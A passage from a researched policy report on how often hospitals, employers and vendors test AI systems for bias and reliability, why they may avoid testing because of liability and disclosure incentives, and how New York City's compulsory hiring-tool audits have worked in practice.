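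Hospitals that bought their models tested them less than better-funded hospitals that had built their own, according to McDill. Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 survey, said an off-the-shelf product may suit patients very different from the buyer's. The hospitals with the most reason to test are therefore often the least able to. The same could be true of a retailer that buys hiring software designed for banks.

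Buying is even more common for generative AI, which produces text such as notes of a doctor's conversation with a patient. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the previous year's rate. Of those, 85% had a product from an outside company other than their record-software supplier, and 29% had developed their own, compared with 55% for predictive AI. If buyers of generative AI also test less than builders do, testing may not have kept pace with this growth.

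Hospitals that did all three kinds of testing on most of their predictive models were slower to adopt generative AI than those that did just one kind. In 2024, 40% of the first group already used it, compared with 61% of the second. Thorough testing may take time, or cautious managers may both test more and wait longer. But only 28% of hospitals that did none of the three used generative AI, so the figures don't show that skipping tests speeds up adoption.

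### What British organisations say gets in the way

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) asked organisations about obstacles to "AI assurance", the British term for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the evidence. CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022) covers recruitment, finance, and connected and self-driving vehicles. Its findings draw on ministers' meetings with AI developers and assurance companies, a symposium, interviews and an online survey, according to CDEI's *From roadmap to reality* (2022).

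The law firm Burges Salmon's *Barriers and enablers to effective AI assurance* sets out how important various obstacles were in each sector. Six of them are:

| Obstacle | Recruitment | Finance | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand, inside or outside the organisation | High | Medium | High |
| Not knowing which techniques exist | Medium | High | Low |
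| Not knowing which standards exist | Not identified | High | Medium |
| No clearly signposted best practice | Not identified | High | High |
| Lack of guidance | Not identified | Medium | Medium |

Lack of knowledge or skills is the only one of the six obstacles that ranks high in all three sectors. In recruitment, the sector closest to the retailer's hiring software, the other high-ranking obstacle is lack of demand. Neither a shortage of guidance nor unfamiliar standards came up there, but unclear pass marks could still be an explanation, because people who haven't started testing may not have noticed that they have no pass mark. Financial firms, which have long experience of checking statistical models, identified all six obstacles.

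The rankings don't show how many organisations named each obstacle, and they combine survey answers with views from meetings that included companies selling assurance. "Lack of demand" could also mean either that the retailer's managers wanted a test but no customer would have cared, or that the managers saw no need for one. Publicity about biased hiring software might persuade managers who see no need for a test, but managers who already want one might need a customer or regulator to ask for the results.

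In a report on defence and security, Imperial College London found that skills shortages in government organisations raised demand for outside assurance, as did the wish for an independent test. Confusion about the services on offer, lack of funding and slow purchasing held demand back. An organisation that lacks the skills to run a fairness toolkit may still get an outside audit if it can pay for one and work out what to buy.

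Vocabulary causes some of the confusion. The British technology ministry, DSIT, argues that differences in frameworks and terminology between sectors and countries have limited the adoption of responsible AI. It had little evidence of what managers understood by the terms, so it commissioned DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies*, which surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers and interviewed 30 business leaders. A shop manager who compares a chatbot's answers with the refund policy may not realise that this counts as assurance, and would then say in a survey that the shop does none.

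The British government also wants more organisations to buy assurance, and its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* aims to create a "world-leading" market for it. Research with that purpose naturally focuses more on removing obstacles than on organisations that may have little need for an audit.

### What predicts whether someone uses a fairness toolkit?

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed individuals rather than organisations. They recruited 181 people with programming skills through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. The largest groups were software developers, project managers and people who work with data. They favoured people already familiar with fairness toolkits, so the survey doesn't measure how many people have never heard of these toolkits.

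Participants used a seven-point scale to rate statements about how useful and easy to use they found the toolkits, whether colleagues thought they should use them, whether they had support and resources, whether they enjoyed using the toolkits, whether using them had become a habit, and whether they intended to use them. They also reported how often they used the toolkits. Voria and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each rating was linked to intention and use, holding the other ratings constant.

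Expected usefulness had the strongest link with intention to use toolkits, at 0.47. If one participant expects toolkits to be one standard deviation more useful than another does, and their other ratings are the same, the model predicts that the first participant's intention to use them will be 0.47 standard deviations stronger. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. Habit had the next strongest link, at 0.32.

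Habit was the best predictor of how often people used a toolkit, with a link of about 0.45. (The paper prints 0.543, but its other figures for the same link imply 0.45, so two digits are probably transposed.) Intention to use one was a much weaker predictor, at 0.16. Ease of use and colleagues' opinions had no statistically significant link with intention, and employer support had none with intention or use.

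Because the researchers measured everything in a single questionnaire, their model can show which answers tend to go together, but not that changing one would change another. The result for habit is especially hard to interpret, because someone who runs a toolkit every week will report both frequent use and a habit, which are nearly the same answer. Voria and colleagues recommend following people over time, which would help to show whether a routine leads to lasting use.

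The survey doesn't show that an employer's support is unimportant either. The estimated link between support and use was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.20, so the true link could be zero or modest. Support may also affect how useful people expect a toolkit to be. For example, if a manager at the retailer began acting on the quarterly impact ratio, the analyst who calculates it might rate the toolkit as more useful.

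It is also surprising that ease of use didn't matter, since nearly everyone in the tutoring trial said a toolkit had to fit easily into existing work. But a toolkit with simple commands can still be a poor fit, for example when it needs group labels that a team's applicant file doesn't have.

Voria and colleagues left price out of their model because most toolkits are free, and they did not separately measure fear of liability or unclear pass marks. The model accounted for 63% of the variation in intention to use the toolkits but only 41% of the variation in use, so causes they didn't measure could explain much of the remaining variation.

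### Surveys with something to sell

Commercial surveys are more recent and cover more kinds of business. The testing company QualiZeal and the research firm HFS surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at US companies, and Deccan Chronicle reported the main results in *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026). If both percentages refer to all 101 respondents, about 58 worked at companies with generative AI in live use and about 15 at companies with a purpose-built approach to testing it.

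Despite the low figure, the other companies may have been testing too. A team that keeps 200 questions and correct answers in a spreadsheet might say its approach isn't "purpose-built". A company that bought a testing product and rarely opens it might say it has one. QualiZeal sells testing, so it has an interest in the difference. Even if the companies had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 15% would be about seven percentage points either way.

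EY, which sells audit and technology risk services, surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that organisations' processes and controls weren't keeping pace with their use of AI (EY, 2026). "Controls" can include approval forms and written policies as well as tests, so a company could tighten all its controls without measuring how often its chatbot gives a wrong answer.

The market research firm Black Book surveyed 182 hospital leaders in late 2025. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% for large hospital groups and 2.3% for small hospitals. If a small hospital's budget for IT quality were $500,000, 2.3% would be $11,500, which wouldn't pay an analyst for long. This supports cost as an explanation, although a low budget can also mean that managers don't consider the work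 important.

Eighty per cent of the same leaders said it was hard to verify vendors' claims about AI without formal governance. That fits the difficulties of testing a bought product, but the statement assumes that formal governance is the solution. Even a hospital with an excellent governance committee can't check a vendor's claims if the contract doesn't give it the necessary data.

The technology news site VentureBeat surveys its readers and panel members about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on 140 responses from August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure affecting customers.

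That sounds like a damning result for the tests, but it counts companies with at least one failure, so companies that release more features are more likely to be included. Suppose a company releases 50 features a year, and each one that passes its tests has a 2% chance of causing such a failure. The chance of at least one failure during the year is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

Even if 98% of the features that passed testing worked properly, 61% of companies could still report a failure. A manager who remembers a feature that passed and then failed may trust the next test less. Most respondents still expected to invest more in checking, though. When VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, 26% chose monitoring of systems in use and 21% chose automated evaluation. Only 11% expected no increase.

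VentureBeat's trends are less reliable. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, but use across the whole market is very unlikely to have nearly doubled in a month. Each survey has a different group of respondents, who choose to take part, so the increase probably has more to do with who replied than with a change in use.

### Who answers, and what they can't say

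In the QualiZeal survey, 37% of companies running AI had no named function accountable for its quality. In the 2024 hospital survey, only 3% of hospitals said none of the people or committees listed was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Hospitals may well be better organised, but their figure may also be lower because the form had five options and let respondents tick as many as they liked. Three-quarters of hospitals ticked more than one, and a quarter ticked four, so it may be as unclear who does the testing there as it is at the retailer.

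Senior people may also not know what happens in practice. The chief information officer typically completes the hospital form, but only 55% of hospitals said a designated senior executive was accountable for evaluating models. In the others, the person reporting on the tests is often not responsible for them. That may explain why so many answered "don't know". An executive is more likely to know that the hospital has an AI committee, as 66% of hospitals did, than whether the committee tested the sepsis model last year.

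Hospitals can have high rates of testing and still make little use of the audit tools in Ojewale and colleagues' catalogue. The form records whether a hospital has evaluated its models but not how, and an analyst can calculate an error rate in a spreadsheet. Even the 152 auditors surveyed in 2022 rarely followed a standardised framework.

The hospital surveys are the strongest evidence on how many deployers test, but they don't ask why a hospital doesn't. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks hospitals to rate obstacles to exchanging patients' records, including extra costs and incompatible systems, as major, minor or not a barrier. It has no such list for testing AI. The association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) adds questions about the use of AI agents but none about why models go untested. A hospital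 that saw no need to test its scheduling model would give the same answer, "none", as one that couldn't afford to test it or one whose lawyer had advised against creating a record of the results.

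## Why legal liability can discourage testing

A hospital that takes a lawyer's advice not to record test results may be acting in its own financial interest. Testing a model can reveal a problem in time to fix it, but it can also produce a document that helps people sue over harm the model has already done. Economists have studied when a firm is better off not knowing about such problems, and it depends largely on how much a court could find out without the firm's tests.

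### When not knowing is cheaper

Consider a retailer deciding whether to test its hiring software for bias. The following calculation is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. It uses these quantities:

- c is the cost of the test, including staff time.
- p is the probability that the software has a defect.
- U is the liability the retailer can expect if there is a defect and nobody tests for it.
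- F is the cost of repairing a defect.
- K is the liability for a defect that the retailer knows about and doesn't repair.
- R is the extra exposure for past harm that comes from having a record of the test.

Without a test, the expected cost is p × U. With a test, the retailer pays c for certain. If it finds a defect, it also pays for either the repair or the liability for leaving the defect alone, whichever is cheaper, and it faces the extra exposure R. Testing saves money when:

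c < p × (U − min(F, K) − R)

Let p be 0.2, U $1 million, F $400,000 and c $50,000, and let K be more than F, so that the retailer would repair any defect it found. If the record adds no exposure, the right-hand side is:

0.2 × ($1,000,000 − $400,000 − $0) = $120,000

The test costs less than that, so the retailer runs it. If the record adds $400,000 of exposure, the figure drops to:

0.2 × ($1,000,000 − $400,000 − $400,000) = $40,000

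Now the retailer is better off not testing, although the software is just as likely to be defective and the repair costs the same.

Free tools lower only c. If $5,000 of the $50,000 was for a software licence, switching to a free toolkit would still leave a cost of $45,000, which is too much. With R above $600,000, the retailer would turn down even a test that cost nothing.

Expensive repairs discourage testing, just as a damaging record does. A retailer that bought its hiring software may have to replace the whole product to fix a defect. If replacement cost $900,000, the retailer would pay at most $20,000 for a test, even if R were zero. An organisation that seems afraid of lawsuits may instead be avoiding tests because it couldn't act on a bad result.

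R also depends on when the test takes place. If software has screened applicants for three years before its first test, the results are evidence about three years of rejections, whereas a test in the week before launch can't reveal past harm because there hasn't been any. The longer an organisation uses the software untested, the more reason it has to keep postponing the first test.

### Liability rules and insurance

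Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) compared how these rules affect a firm's decision to investigate a risk. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads firms to gather the amount of information that is best for society. The firm bears the whole cost of the harm, so what it saves by learning about a risk early is also what society saves.

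Under a negligence rule, Shavell's answer depends on details such as whether the court considers the firm's decision to investigate or only its precautions. Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 paper that negligence can even lead firms to investigate too much, because a firm escapes liability if it learns what the law requires and complies.

So the basic theory predicts that liability encourages testing, but it assumes that firms care only about their average costs and have no insurance. It also has no equivalent of R, because if a court will make the firm pay for all the harm it did, a test record can't increase what it owes. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explicitly make a similar assumption in their model, that courts work perfectly. In practice, much of the harm that hiring software does may never reach a court unless somebody's test reveals it.

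Insurance can discourage testing even if courts are perfect. Suppose a dangerous system costs its owner $100,000 a year in premiums and precautions, a safe one costs $20,000, and the two are equally likely. A firm that tests its system will pay $60,000 on average. A firm that doesn't test pays a premium based on the average risk and can't match its precautions to the danger, so it pays a total of, say, $65,000. A cautious firm may prefer a certain $65,000 to an even chance of paying $20,000 or $100,000.

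Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can make learning about a risk not worthwhile under either liability rule, even when the information is free. Free audit tools may therefore not be enough. The result depends on the insurer adjusting the premium to what the firm has learned. In their earlier models of negligence, information was worth having if the insurer couldn't tell who had it.

Some evidence suggests that insurance weakens the effect of liability. Studies that Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite found that American doctors rarely paid malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside directors of companies had to pay personally in only 13 cases in 25 years. But insurers can raise the premium of a customer with a history of claims, so an insured firm still bears some of the cost of its accidents. A large company can also afford a gamble with $80,000 at stake, so this reason for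 not testing applies more to small organisations.

### Having to publish the results

A firm may also avoid testing because it would have to tell its customers what it found. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule that makes firms publish any test results with one that lets them keep the results private. Under both rules, firms can choose whether to test.

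This example uses invented numbers to illustrate their argument. Suppose a vendor's hiring product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The vendor would earn $16 million if customers knew the product was safe, $4 million if they knew it was risky and $9 million if they knew nobody had tested it. When publication is voluntary, the vendor can hide a bad result. Customers can't tell whether a vendor that publishes no result failed a test or never ran one, so they trust it a little less than if they knew the product was untested, and it earns $7 million.

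| Publication | After a good result | After a bad result | Average with a test | Without a test | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | $16m | $4m | $10m | $9m | $1m |
| Voluntary | $16m | $7m | $11.5m | $7m | $4.5m |

A vendor whose test costs $3 million will run it only if publication is voluntary. The vendor can then withhold bad results, which makes testing less risky. Customers are also suspicious of a vendor that publishes no results, so skipping the test becomes more expensive.

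Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or compulsory publication can be better for society, because compulsory publication leads to fewer tests but lets customers see all the results. They couldn't find a simple rule for when each is preferable. If a regulator could reliably make firms test, compulsory publication would be better, because firms could no longer avoid publishing by not testing.

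The results are the same under no liability and under liability for negligence, because firms in the model always take enough care to avoid being found negligent. Under strict liability the two regimes are equivalent, because customers know that the firm will compensate them for any harm and so don't need to know the risk. The model also assumes that customers draw sensible conclusions from a vendor's silence, that a firm can prove its results are genuine, and that the state has some chance of discovering a test that a firm has hidden.

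Matthews and Postlewaite had made a similar point about compulsory disclosure in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. They group the 1985 paper with work in which information is costly to acquire, while Polinsky and Shavell describe it as a model in which acquiring information costs nothing. The difference matters for free audit tools because a firm that refuses a free test is not doing so to save money on the test.

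Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, reached the more optimistic conclusion that when disclosure is voluntary, firms never test too little and may test too much. Buyers in this model purchase one item whatever its quality, so a good test result mainly moves money from one seller to another. The model therefore understates the social value of tests that would stop people from buying something harmful.

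In Golding's model, a firm can also easily hide a bad result by saying that it never ran the test. If one test in four is inconclusive and quality is spread evenly, the equations imply that firms will conceal the results for the worst third of the products whose tests worked. Half of all products would then be labelled "quality unknown", and for half of those the maker would know that the quality was poor.

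This theory fits vendors better than deployers. The retailer's job applicants don't choose its hiring software, and most will never know which product it uses. But the retailer is the vendor's customer and can ask for test results before it buys. In the example above, if more buyers did this and a vendor that disclosed no results earned $5 million instead of $7 million, the value of a voluntary test would rise from $4.5 million to $5.5 million.

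Dranove and Jin also review other reasons for keeping good results private. A seller may fear having to publish again when the results are worse, or the standard for a good result may be unclear. Both reasons could apply to a vendor whose product narrowly passes the four-fifths rule this year.

### Can a court demand the results?

In the United States, someone who sues an organisation can usually obtain the results of its internal tests. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows each side in a lawsuit to demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged. If a rejected applicant sued a retailer for discrimination, a spreadsheet showing an impact ratio of 0.70 would normally qualify. Deleting the spreadsheet once a lawsuit was expected could lead to separate penalties.

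Companies have reason to take the risk of liability seriously. Polinsky and Shavell point to litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which failure to disclose a risk became an issue. One news story they cite was about documents showing that Guidant, a medical device maker, had considered warning doctors of hazards.

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo about the retailer's hiring software may therefore stay private, but privilege doesn't cover the number of women the software rejected. A related protection covers material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. An analyst's routine quarterly check would probably not qualify, even if the analyst sent a copy to the legal department.

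Some companies have their lawyers commission the audit to get as much protection as possible. In the earlier calculation, this lowers R but raises c, because lawyers charge for their time. It can also make repairs harder, because the lawyers may keep the results from the recruiters and analysts who would have to change the hiring process. A company that uses a privileged audit to defend itself in court will generally have to give up at least part of the privilege.

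The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give lenders a privilege to withhold the results of a voluntary "self-test" from regulators and applicants who might use them against the lender. The standard example is sending out testers who pose as borrowers to see whether staff treat them differently. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege.

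The privilege covers only tests that create new information, not analysis of records the lender already has. It therefore doesn't protect a bank that runs a fairness toolkit on last year's loan decisions, which is one of the most obvious uses of such a toolkit. Sending made-up applications through the credit model looks more like the protected kind of test, but it would reveal less about how the model had treated real customers. The lender can also lose the privilege by disclosing the results or relying on them as a defence.

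The retailer has no equivalent for its hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, notes that no federal body had created a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for employers that audit their tools under a local or state law. An employer that published an audit could therefore give evidence to people who wanted to sue it under other laws.

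Most of this applies only to the United States. Courts in many other countries give the parties less power to demand each other's documents, so R is probably smaller there.

### Laws that reward testing

Some states have tried to make test records legally useful to the organisations that hold them. In October 2025, California brought in employment regulations that make anti-bias testing relevant to claims that an automated system discriminated. A court can consider the quality, scope, date and results of the testing, and how the employer responded to the results. It can also consider the lack of any testing.

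Connecticut's SB5 takes a similar approach. The law doesn't require bias audits, but it allows courts and the state's human rights commission to consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they evaluate a discrimination claim, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer can't defend itself by saying that the software made the decision. The law's framework for automated employment tools takes effect in October 2027.

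These rules add something that the earlier calculation left out, which is the value of a clean result. There is an 80% chance that the retailer's software has no defect. If a record of a clean test would save the retailer $20,000 in legal costs, the expected benefit is:

0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000

Adding this $16,000 to the earlier $40,000 gives $56,000. That is more than the $50,000 the test costs, so the retailer now runs it, even though a bad result would still add $400,000 of legal exposure.

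Neither state offers a safe harbour. If the retailer finds a ratio of 0.70 and changes its process, the record should help it, but if it carries on as before, the record shows that it knew. Although this is sensible as policy, it does little to reassure an employer that can't repair the software or easily replace it.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to a safe harbour. It offered a defence to an organisation that discovered a violation through its own testing or review and cured it, if the organisation also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, so it is more useful as an example of how to design such a defence than as protection to rely on. Dana's *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* had already argued for reducing liability in exchange for safety in nanotechnology, where there was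 also little information about the risks.

The risk of federal enforcement has fallen. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing this doctrine. The order didn't repeal the employment law behind the doctrine, and rejected applicants can still sue.

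States have meanwhile become stricter as federal agencies have lost interest. In Illinois, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. A retailer with shops in several states therefore still has to worry about liability under state law.

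### Why ignorance is a poor defence

Under a law that prohibits discriminatory effects, such as the one in Illinois, an employer whose software discriminates is liable whether or not it tested the software. By not testing, the employer avoids creating one piece of evidence, which helps only if applicants would struggle to prove their case without it.

Plaintiffs may be able to show bias even if the retailer never tests its system. A plaintiff who can demand test results can normally demand applicant records too, and a statistician can calculate the impact ratio from those, so the retailer would learn the ratio from its opponent. The calculation is harder if the records don't show which groups applicants belong to, which gives some employers a reason not to collect that information. But plaintiffs don't always need statistics. *Null Compliance* notes that the first settlement of a US case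 over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a system that automatically screened out all older applicants.

A negligence case usually depends on what a reasonable organisation would have known and done. Not testing can therefore become riskier when other organisations test. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI test at least some of their models for bias, so a hospital that had tested none might struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to.

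A small increase in liability for untested defects can change the decision. In the example with R at $400,000, the retailer would start testing if U rose from $1 million to more than $1.05 million. A court that treated the missing test as a sign of carelessness could easily add more than $50,000.

American courts haven't always held the lack of a test against a company, though. Bexis (2010) lists product liability cases in which courts refused to recognise a separate duty to test. In a 1972 case about a rope sling, an Iowa court reversed the verdict and said that testing mattered only if there was substantial evidence of a defect. Under these cases, an injured person can't win merely by showing that the company ran no tests, but the company can still be liable if its product was defective. The list is one-sided, since Bexis calls such a duty "misbegotten" and collected only cases that reject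 it.

The argument that ignorance is a poor defence is strongest where someone is likely to sue even if the employer doesn't test. An employer that doesn't test may never have to defend itself if the harm is hard to see and spread over thousands of applicants, none of whom has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Do firms really avoid tests for this reason?

There is very little direct evidence that legal liability discourages testing. *Null Compliance* argues that employers in New York have "a strong incentive toward deliberate ignorance", because a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. It draws on older research into "trapped administrators", who conclude that their interests depend on preventing or evading research into their work. But the study recorded which employers had published audits, and could not observe an employer deciding not to run one. An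 employer with no audit on its website may have completed one and withheld it.

The other kinds of evidence are inconclusive. Few interviewees raised legal worries, and the hospital surveys included no questions about reasons. The economic papers show that avoiding tests can be rational under certain assumptions, but they didn't measure how often firms avoid them. Golding concluded that the results of such models are very sensitive to their assumptions.

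The best evidence that liability discourages testing would be a memo in which a lawyer told a company not to test its AI. Such memos may well exist, but lawyer-client privilege would normally keep them out of court, and a company has no reason to show one to a researcher.

Lawyers' public advice, however, favours testing. The Washington Legal Foundation paper, which a lawyer and a partner at the firm Nelson Mullins wrote for employers, recommends testing for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit, and documenting what the employer does about them. It also advises employers to write audit support into their contracts with vendors. But law firms earn money from compliance work, and their public advice may be more virtuous than what they tell a worried client.

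Researchers could learn more by studying what happens when the law changes. A rule like Connecticut's changes the legal value of a test record, but not the price of the tools, the skills of the staff or the quality of the data. If employers there start testing much more than similar employers in states without such a rule, fear of liability was probably holding some of them back. If they don't, that would suggest that the obstacle lies elsewhere, or that employers don't trust the courts to give them credit for a test. Someone would need to survey employers before October 2027, while the old rules still apply, to find out how many already test.

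## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City has gone further than Connecticut by making testing compulsory. Since 5 July 2023, employers that screen applicants with certain kinds of software have had to get an independent audit every year and publish the results. Most of these employers lease the software from a vendor, as the retailer does, so the law is a rare chance to see what deployers do when they have to audit. Very few have published results, and the wording of the law makes it hard to tell why.

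### Who has to audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. The definition excludes programs that only transcribe interviews, but it can cover a program that sorts CVs even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

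The employer has to arrange the audit, and the vendor has no duties under the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most software companies are based elsewhere.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, considers this to happen only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

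Suppose the retailer ranks applicants by weighting the software's score at 40%, work experience at 30% and a phone interview at 30%. The score counts for more than any other criterion, so the retailer needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer counts for more than experience. As long as the retailer never uses the score to overrule a recruiter, it can then skip the audit, even though it uses the same software on the same applicants.

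The retailer makes this judgement itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on a late draft of the rules and found that campaign groups had predicted the problem. These groups wanted the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry commenters wanted.

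### What the employer has to publish

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's worked example this produces 23 ratios. The ratios don't cover age or disability. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the decision that matters. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But the retailer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men. The ratio for interviews is:

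0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25

The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the audit date, the data source, and the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

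### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for these documents in October and November 2023. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed.

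| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of them used a tool that the law covers. If 27 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, the 14 audits would mean that about half complied, but if 160 did, the rate would be about 9%.

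Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is out of scope, or might never have heard of the law. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to keep private. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, or put the documents where the students didn't look. An outsider can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law.

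The documents were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits. The emails to employers brought in two reports that the students had missed. Journalists had the same trouble. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding only five companies' results soon after the law came into force, while Wright and colleagues found 14 employers' reports within a month.

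The sample consisted mainly of organisations that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Employers that hire warehouse and shop workers may use screening software more often. The search also took place four months into enforcement, when auditors were still scarce.

A longer search found more reports, but still only 44. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on it between July 2023 and early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. The reports covered 116 audits, each giving the results for one tool and one type of job. Vendors had published some of the reports voluntarily. The collection included audits for around ten companies in the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue, or about 2% of the list.

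By one industry estimate, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. The gap between 2% and 98% overstates the shortfall in audits, because a system that only stores CVs and schedules interviews doesn't need one. But many of these systems also rank or filter applicants, and probably more than ten of the companies give the results much weight.

Even employers that had published one audit didn't reliably publish another. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the employers that didn't publish again may have stopped using the tool, which would end their duty to audit it.

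### Vendors, clients and missing data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits in the second half of 2023, including auditors, lawyers and consultants. The calculation was easy, but getting the data was much harder because the employer had to commission the audit while the vendor often held the records. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" and described having to be aggressive to obtain data. Others encountered non-disclosure agreements between their clients and the vendors.

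This is the best evidence that a deployer's dependence on its vendor can obstruct an audit even when the law requires the deployer to carry one out. The city reduced the problem somewhat by letting employers rely, to some extent, on an audit that the vendor commissions. An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributes its own records.

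Some clients had no records of applicants' sex or race to contribute. They told auditors they didn't collect such data because it was sensitive, and a few concluded that their hiring therefore couldn't be biased. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Auditors also reported that people in the industry still guessed applicants' sex and race from their names, although the city doesn't allow it.

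Bad results shocked clients. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief. They first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. Another auditor's clients were "frugal" with their data until the first results showed a problem, and then handed over everything. These clients evidently cared about the results, and at least some had expected good ones.

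Several auditors thought the audits had done some good inside companies. One said the process produced a single document about the AI system, which gave other employees the confidence to comment on how the company used it. But clients asked from the start whether an audit was worth the money, given how easily they could argue that the law didn't apply to them.

The interviews don't include employers, and auditors have a commercial interest in a stricter law. The auditors' complaints about data are more convincing than their opinions on how many employers are cheating, because they dealt with the data directly but met only employers that had considered an audit.

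### What the published audits are worth

If an auditor has no usable records of how a hiring tool has treated people, the law allows the auditor to use "test data" instead. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough made-up applicants every ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real applicants.

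Three-quarters of the reports used real records, but readers often couldn't tell which employers the records came from. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The law allows audits to pool records from several employers, but a job applicant who reads such a report may learn very little about the employer that posted it.

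Pooling can also hide differences between jobs. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women for warehouse work, and 20 of 50 men and 30 of 50 women for head office. Women are selected for warehouse work at half the men's rate, but when the two jobs are pooled, both rates are 40% and the ratio is 1.00. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

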